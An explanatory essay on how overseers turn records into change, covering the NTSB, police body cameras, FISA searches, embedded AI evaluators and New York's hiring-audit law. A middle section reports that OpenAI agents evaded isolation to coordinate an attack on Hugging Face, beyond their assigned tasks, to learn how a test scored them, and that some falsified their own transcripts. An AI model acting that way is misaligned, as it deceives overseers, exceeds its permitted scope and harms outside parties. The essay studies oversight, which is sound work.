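That is a high rate for a body that cannot enforce its recommendations, but it probably overstates the board's influence. The NTSB chooses what to ask for and decides whether the response is good enough. A recommendation to add a line to a checklist counts the same as one to install new equipment on every airliner in the country. Some recipients would also have made the change without being asked, because a fatal crash had already frightened them.

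The FAA's record is less impressive. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, an analysis of about 25 years of data, found that 1,396 of the NTSB's 1,752 aviation recommendations went to the FAA. In nearly a quarter of these, the board either closed the file with the FAA's response rated unacceptable or replaced the recommendation after a later crash. Of the 187 still open, about one in three had an unacceptable response.

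One of the FAA's slowest responses concerned the recorders themselves. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident. The NTSB had been asking for 25-hour recorders since 2018, after it lost the cockpit recording of a near-collision at San Francisco in the same way. The FAA had proposed a 25-hour rule only shortly before the blowout, and only for new aircraft. In May 2024 Congress required longer cockpit recordings on existing airliners too, within six years.

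The NTSB had been right about the recorders for more than five years before anyone with the power to act agreed. It still depends on Congress to turn its recommendations into law. In 2026 it published a document comparing its latest recommendations with two bills. One recommendation was that aircraft in busy airspace carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The ROTOR Act would require this, but the ALERT Act, as the board read it, would not.

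### Police footage settles complaints, and the commissioner decides the punishment

Body cameras give police forces recordings of their officers at work. In Washington, DC, the police department chose at random which officers would get cameras first, so David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock could test whether the cameras changed what officers did. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), they compared roughly 1,200 officers who had cameras with 1,000 who didn't, and reported no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public.

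The trial could have missed a modest effect, because officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had one, which would make the two groups behave more alike. It also tested the effect of wearing a camera without changing who watched the footage or what they did about it. An officer on an ordinary shift could reasonably expect that nobody would ever watch the footage. In that respect the cameras were like the prescription databases that doctors were free to ignore, which also had little effect.

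New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board investigates complaints that police officers used excessive force or abused their authority. Without video, many of its cases rest on conflicting accounts, and the board can't decide them. In a 2020 report on body cameras, the board said it could reach a clear finding, sometimes in the officer's favour, about twice as often with the footage as without any video.

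But the police commissioner has the final say on discipline and can reject the board's recommendation. Since a 2019 change to the city's charter, a commissioner who departs from the recommendation has had to explain why in writing.

Whether better evidence leads to more punishment depends on the commissioner. In an invented example, suppose the board receives 100 complaints, can resolve 40, and finds misconduct in 10 of those, and the commissioner disciplines half of the 10 officers. Footage then lets the board resolve 80 complaints and find misconduct in 20. The number of officers punished rises from five to ten if the commissioner still disciplines half, but stays at five if he disciplines only a quarter.

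### Judges who could refuse to approve the searches

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This inevitably includes messages between those foreigners and Americans. The FBI can search part of this collection for an American's name or email address, and its software logs the searches. Justice Department lawyers check samples of the logged searches and report breaches to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which must approve the rules for searching, normally once a year.

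In 2018 Congress required the agencies to record every search term relating to an American. The FBI's logs didn't separate these searches from the rest, so nobody could count them. Judge James Boasberg rejected the FBI's argument that its existing logs were enough and refused to approve its search rules as written. After an appeal court upheld his ruling on this point in 2019, the FBI had its staff mark searches about Americans and write down a reason before reading the contents of the messages they found.

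Better records didn't stop improper searches by themselves. In April 2022 another judge, Rudolph Contreras, called the FBI's problems "persistent and widespread". He approved the rules because the FBI had recently made further changes. Until 2021, the FBI's software had included the Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. Staff now had to choose to include it, and large batches of searches needed a lawyer's approval. Contreras warned that if these changes didn't work, the court might have to limit how many FBI staff could use the data.

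The Director of National Intelligence publishes the number of search terms about Americans each year:

| Year to November | FBI search terms about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million |
| 2022 | About 119,000 |
| 2023 | About 57,000 |
| 2024 | About 5,500 |

The 96% fall in the first year is less dramatic than it looks, because more than half of the 2021 searches concerned possible victims of a foreign hacking campaign against American infrastructure. The counts also don't show how many searches were improper. A careless agent who has to tick a box before searching the data may skip the search, which reduces the count and probably the number of mistakes, but could also lose a useful lead.

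The judges were only partly responsible for the fall. Section 702 would expire unless Congress renewed it, and the FBI knew that members of both parties were angry about the searches. In April 2024 Congress wrote several of the new restrictions into law and renewed the programme for only two years, so the FBI had to defend its record again in 2026.

### Six days inside OpenAI

No court or regulator approved the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed to let it in. Shortly before that agreement, according to The Decoder, METR had urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation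 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke to nine of OpenAI's researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't test the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and said was closed to its own researchers too.

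METR established from this material that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and agents succeeded, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

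The investigators also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. Many transcripts had pieces missing, however, so the investigators had records of only a little over 90% of what the agents did there.

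A similar comparison of two records exposed false logs in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. But OpenAI supplied both records here, so the check would have missed any agent absent from both. The investigators also couldn't rule out that agents had altered some of the messages before OpenAI copied them.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. Some of the agents that sent the messages ran on that same model. METR describes its AI analysts as often unreliable and expects that they made errors nobody has caught.

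METR had no power to demand data from OpenAI, but it got more by explaining what was missing. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of these transcripts in its drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The company presumably preferred a longer visit to a published report that described its data as incomplete.

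The limits on METR's questions mattered more than the limits on its data. The agreement covered the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July and listed seven questions, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how good OpenAI's safeguards were and whether its planned repairs would work. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

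METR could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it couldn't say whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack. California has now put that question to a court in its lawsuit. METR also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own account of the incident, which it hadn't seen before publication.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't public. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR could say when a redaction mattered, and it stated that no redaction had removed anything important except where it noted otherwise in the report.

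METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from letting investigators in again, and they admit that this affected their judgement as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but an accident investigator with a legal right to examine the wreckage has much less reason to worry about losing access in future.

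The agreement did not require OpenAI to act on the findings or reply to them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits the assessment with informing the company's own analysis, which is some influence, though an outsider can't tell how much.

### Evaluators with desks at the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give independent evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything about its safety work, because some details would help criminals or competitors, but it can let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

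Six METR evaluators use Anthropic's internal tools in its offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

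In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, an awkward conclusion for Anthropic. Readers can't check most of METR's reasons for this view.

Two weeks earlier, METR had published another review, this one with no redactions, although the terms were worse. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they had read only the company's internal report, so they had few secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because an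 evaluator who sees more learns more that the company will want to hide.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four evaluators, each with a separate task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

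Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

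| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind (reinforcement learning) | Confined to that run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
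| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's limit is serious. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype it never intended to release. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar prototype today, it couldn't tell the public.

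Other researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read employees' internal messages. Evaluators at Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen them over time.

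None of the published terms lets an evaluator order a company to change a model or delay its release. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can give OpenAI such orders, and Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access there.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and that its questions had slowed others down (Not For Private Gain, 2026). He also said that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that has scrutinised OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee intervened. It sees other signs that the foundation may not supervise the company independently enough. If the committee ignored Transluce's findings about an internal model, the public would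 probably never learn of them.

### What turned reading into change

Each of these overseers needed someone else's power, a duty to reply, an audience or control over a renewal:

| Overseer | Who can act on its findings | Must anyone reply? | Who can end the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The FAA and Congress | Yes, formally | Congress |
| New York's complaints board | The police commissioner | Yes, if the commissioner departs from its recommendation | The city, by changing its laws |
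| Surveillance court | The court itself, by withholding approval | Yes, to obtain approval | Congress |
| Evaluators at AI companies | The company and, at OpenAI, a committee of the foundation's board | Not under the published terms | The company, by not inviting them back |

Control over renewal seems to have worked best. The FBI needed a judge to approve its rules and Congress to vote to keep the programme, so it couldn't wait for the criticism to pass. Both decisions also had a date, unlike the NTSB's recommendations, which the FAA can leave open for years with no penalty other than a poor grade.

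Anthropic and OpenAI don't need METR's approval to train their next models, but METR needs their permission to return for another evaluation. The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) relied on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator that expects to depend on a company's goodwill next year has a reason to soften its report this year, even if neither side mentions it.

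A duty to reply is weaker, but it is easy to meet and leaves every decision with the recipient. Because the FAA put its refusals in writing, InvestigateTV could count them a quarter of a century later. Apollo's agreement includes a small version of this duty. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can publish that it declined. A company could promise much more, such as a public answer to each of an evaluator's recommendations within 90 days, without giving the evaluator any power over its models.

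The effect of publicity depends on who reads the findings. NPR reports that METR's findings at Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation of AI systems that build other AI systems. Lawmakers could act on those calls, but the redactions would make it hard for them to judge the evidence for themselves. A company can also benefit from the publicity of inviting an evaluator in, whatever the evaluator finds.

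There is a reasonable case for denying some overseers the power to punish. Engineers may speak more freely to an investigator who can't fine their employer, and American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages partly for that reason. METR describes OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming, and they might have been less so with a prosecutor. But the NTSB has a legal right to the evidence, and a separate regulator can act on its findings. METR had no such right at OpenAI, and their agreement kept it from asking whether the company's safeguards had failed.

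## Why do record and audit laws with penalties go unenforced?

An oversight body may not use its power to fine. Since 5 July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias and to publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can fine employers that don't comply. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent about 18 months searching for the published audits and knew of no case in which the department had enforced the law.

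These laws go unenforced for four main reasons: employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, the department waits for complaints from people who can't see the software, the department has had too little staff and skill, and governments choose which laws to enforce.

### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by system, job posting or applicant. If they are counted by system, the maximum fine is $547,500 a year for each system.

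The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool advanced. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of the group that scored above the median. The impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Gerchick and colleagues give a simple example:

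| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced 39 of them, their ratio would have been 0.78.

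Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies if it publishes that figure, and the city's guidance confirms that employers don't have to act on the outcome, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. By contrast, Illinois amendments in force since January 2026 require employers to give notice of AI use and also prohibit them from using AI to discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

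The audits New York requires don't have to cover age. An audit of Workday's software could have complied with the law without testing for the age discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges in his lawsuit.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the search and follow-up emails turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

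These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they can't prove that a single employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why an outsider might find nothing, and the reasons differ in their legal consequences:

| Possible reason | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
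| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
| It notifies candidates by email or post | Not by doing so, since the law allows this |
| It posted the documents where the students couldn't find them | Probably, since the summary must be conspicuous |

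The researchers could count the employers that complied, but they couldn't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many employers the law covered. They call this "null compliance".

The department's definition of a covered tool causes much of the difficulty in enforcing the law. The law applies if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. If one employer gives the score 45% of the weight and work experience 40%, and another employer using the same software reverses the two figures, only the first needs an audit. An applicant can't see the weights, and an employer can change them without changing the software.

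Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That may be a success for the law, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a breach.

The study has limits. The students searched only four months after the law took effect, and most of the employers they sampled hire Cornell graduates. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. But a larger search by Gerchick and colleagues, which continued until November 2024, found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations. These included about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report found that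 more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Not all of that software scores people, so the gap between the two percentages is an upper limit on how many audits are missing.

### Published audits can hide a low ratio

An employer that published an audit may still have broken the law or used a biased tool. An official has to read the audit critically to find out.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study were below 0.8, the cutoff under the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The clients' lawyers may have reasoned that a bad ratio could be used in a discrimination suit, while a fine for not publishing was unlikely.

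In the larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from counting by audit, since one audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

The true ratios may be lower than the published ones. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool advanced *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group, and *x* more applicants might belong to it, the group's real selection rate lies between

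s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose that 20 more people in the earlier example didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 instead, the ratio would be 1.00. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figure of 0.80 whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule.

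By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Auditors can also combine data from different jobs, and from different employers that use the same tool. An invented example shows the danger:

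| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Driver | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

A hiring tool can fail the four-fifths rule for each job and still look perfect in an audit that combines the jobs. This also happens in practice. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

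Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too little data of its own. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the resulting ratios don't measure how the tool treats people.

An official could easily notice other faults. Employers must repeat the audit every year if they keep using the tool, but the researchers found follow-up audits for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers or vendors may have stopped using their tools, and an official could have found out by writing to each of them. Some organisations also posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's results.

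### Two complaints in two years

The department relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. Between July 2023 and June 2025, it received two complaints, according to Hoodline (2026).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a critical review of the department's work in December 2025. The comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so benefits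 if employers fear stricter enforcement.

Problems with the hotline only slightly explain why there were so few complaints. If real callers fared as badly as the testers, the two complaints received would mean about eight were attempted, in a city of more than eight million people.

A bigger obstacle is that applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about. On its web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report an employer that "used an AEDT" without the required audit. An applicant would have to know that software had scored the application and that the employer gave the score more weight than anything else. The notice to candidates should disclose the use of the software, but an employer that ignores the law won't send one. Only the employer knows how much weight it gave the score. Applicants also can't sue under Local Law 144 themselves.

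The same department has had much more success with laws whose victims can see the breach. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, Levine (2026) told the city council in May that the department had secured $5 million from three delivery apps that violated the minimum pay rate and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. A courier can compare a payment with the legal minimum, and a restaurant worker knows when a manager changed a shift. None of the cases Levine described involved a hiring tool.

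The department didn't have to wait for complaints. The comptroller concluded that Local Law 144 allows proactive enforcement, although Wright and colleagues write that it gives the department no powers of proactive investigation. Both may be right, since an agency doesn't need a special power to read employers' websites and write to them. The department's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

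### Too few people who could judge an audit

The department carried out one review of its own, in which it examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, with things such as the auditor's independence, the data and whether the summary was properly public.

The department took the names of the companies it reviewed from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists contained employers that had already published an audit, so the review left out employers that had published nothing, which were more likely to be breaking the law.

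Six months before the comptroller's report appeared, Levine's predecessor, Mayuga (2025), told the council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the city had provided no new resources for the job. This is a reasonable defence of an agency that mostly licenses businesses and enforces consumer and labour laws. But the city's technology office had helped the department write the rules for Local Law 144, and the comptroller found that the department didn't consult that office when it judged possible violations, or use its own enforcement workbook.

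The department promised to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It will train staff, track complaints properly, monitor whether employers repeat their audits, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the comptroller had identified. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them even if they are common.

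New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, is getting more money for staff. In May 2026 it was allowed 561 employees, the most in its history, but had 409, so more than a quarter of its posts were empty. The mayor's budget pays for 181 new posts by the 2029 financial year. The first 77 are for "major new laws", which probably don't include Local Law 144 because it is five years old.

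Many EU countries were late even in naming the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. Each member state had to designate them by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points included only eight of the 27 countries, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). The number of working authorities may have been higher, because some countries could have chosen one that the Commission had not yet listed, or lower, because some listed authorities may not have hired staff who could read logs.

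Lawmakers also gave the slow designation of enforcement authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's logging duties. Marcelin adds that researchers expect uneven enforcement between countries. A rejected applicant's chance of getting anyone to ask for the log could depend on which country the employer is in.

### When a government changes its mind

Enforcement can also rise or fall while the records, the law and the number of staff stay the same. American financial regulators, for example, stopped prioritising cases about missing text messages after their leadership changed in 2025.

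Impact ratios face the same risk. A low ratio has few consequences under Local Law 144, so the law depends on others to act on it. One is the federal employment regulator, which can pursue employers for disparate impact, meaning a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without good reason. An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate, which makes disparate impact claims well suited to cases about software.

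President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability in April 2025. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls the administration's policy an attack on a "foundational civil rights protection". Burrows chaired the federal regulator when it began applying existing civil rights law to hiring technology, and is also defending that work. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 today has less reason to expect a federal investigation than one that published the same ratio in 2024.

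The order didn't repeal the Civil Rights Act, whose disparate-impact provisions Burrows still considers a crucial protection for workers, and private lawsuits remain possible. New York State has moved the other way, amending its human rights law to address disparate impact, so the same published ratio could now matter more in a state case and less in a federal one.

Politics in New York City has favoured enforcement since January 2026. Mayuga had promised the council an "education-first approach". Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, promises "zero tolerance" for companies that break the law. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, he presented an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decision-making among his priorities, points to a new research and analytics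 division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

A council bill from May 2026 would create an office for AI oversight inside the department. The office would have an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* orders research into how such tools affect employees. These steps make fines under Local Law 144 more likely, but the portal would help only applicants who already suspect that software rejected them.

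### Which of these causes could better logs cure?

Logs could help enforcement most by limiting employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and the employer says the score is a minor factor. The log shows that recruiters advanced 190 of the 200 highest scorers and only 10 of the other 800. This doesn't prove that the score was a major factor, because the recruiters might have reached the same conclusions by reading the applications. But if the log also shows that nobody opened most of those 800 applications, the employer will struggle to explain what else it based those rejections on.

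If the duty to keep logs applies only to covered tools, an employer that considers itself exempt won't keep the log that could show it is covered. A city could avoid this by imposing the duty on all employers that use software to score or rank applicants, and by requiring a short annual statement from them of how much weight they give the score. The EU AI Act partly addresses the problem by requiring a provider that thinks its hiring tool isn't high-risk to write down why. If an authority asks for that assessment and receives nothing, it has found a breach.

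Logs would do less to make complaints useful. The software could automatically notify every applicant when it records a score, so people would at least know a tool had assessed them. But an applicant can't work out an impact ratio from one score, because the ratio requires everyone's results. An inspector who can obtain the whole log can calculate the ratio without a complaint, and can do so separately for analysts and drivers.

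Better records would also save some work. The six researchers who collected the audits spent hundreds of hours finding them and copying figures from files in different formats. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency in a standard, machine-readable format, and that the agency publish them in one place. Software could then flag low ratios, large amounts of missing data and audits that employers hadn't renewed, but someone would still have to decide what the results meant. The department missed most of the potential problems in 32 published audits, and the raw logs behind them would have been much harder to read.

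Logs can't make a government enforce a law it has decided to ignore, but they can preserve evidence for a private lawsuit or the next government if the company keeps them long enough. The EU's minimum retention period of six months is far shorter than most governments' time in office. If an employer overwrites its audit each year, a new commissioner will have only the latest one.

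## Can record-keeping duties backfire?

Longer and more detailed logs would make laws like New York's easier to enforce, but a duty to keep them can also do damage. Employees may work to make the record look good, people who expect punishment may stop reporting mistakes, and the logs may expose private information about the applicants and workers they describe.

### People adapt to the record

Chappidi and colleagues, who distinguished between records from a system and records about it, also surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They first recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They then invited those who said they had worked with such systems to take the survey, stopping at 100 complete responses. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had five years' experience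 or less.

| What respondents reported about their organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| It records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws and regulations | 31% |
| Employees have tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |
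| Outsiders have queried or challenged its records | 11% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample wasn't representative and nobody compared the answers with the organisations' files. But the figures suggest that organisations already keep many records for their own purposes and that outsiders seldom question them. The 11% includes queries from clients, so regulators probably account for only part of it.

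Chappidi and colleagues call it "accountability capture" when an organisation rearranges its work to produce records for an overseer, and people start working with the record in mind. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who in 1993 described companies reorganising work so that computers could track it. In one of their examples, some employers track office attendance by counting badge swipes, so some staff swipe in, stay briefly and go home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours.

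In a worse case, one respondent said colleagues had changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. The auditors would have seen the false version.

That is a single anecdote, and the survey results are more encouraging overall. Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive. One reported that employees had become more careful with customers' details. A hash chain with regular checkpoints would also expose the trick with the audit.

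Hashes don't help when people change their behaviour before the software writes the entry. A recruiter who has to give a reason for every override might type "insufficient experience" each time. Truck drivers obeyed the recorded limit on their hours but drove faster. AI agents can adapt too, and some of those that attacked Hugging Face experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. The best defence is probably to check a second measure that nobody is trying to satisfy, such as the results of matched test applications.

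### Fear of punishment can leave the file empty

Software can log an agent's actions without anyone's cooperation, but it may not detect a near miss, and it can't record why an engineer ignored a warning. An overseer often learns about these only if somebody volunteers the information.

Workplace injuries can go unrecorded when people have reasons to keep quiet. American employers must record injuries, and the federal safety regulator, OSHA, uses the figures to decide where to send inspectors. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published a survey of more than 1,000 occupational health practitioners. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared their employer would discipline them for reporting an injury, according to the construction magazine ENR.

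Rewards, like threats, can discourage reporting. A systematic review, *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, found that some workers did not report injuries so that they could collect a bonus for avoiding lost working time. According to Insurance Journal (2012), OSHA warned employers that year that a bonus large enough to deter reasonable workers from reporting could breach the employer's record-keeping duties.

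Under-reporting can also point inspectors at the wrong employer. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, a survey at a Korean semiconductor company, cites earlier research by Probst and colleagues on organisations with good and poor safety climates. Workers left 81% of eligible injuries unreported where the climate was poor and 47% where it was good. Suppose two equally large factories have those rates:

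| | Actual injuries | Share reported | Injuries on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory with a poor safety climate | 200 | 19% | 38 |
| Factory with a good safety climate | 100 | 53% | 53 |

An inspector who relied on the files would visit the safer factory. A regulator that ranked AI companies by their reported incidents could make the same mistake.

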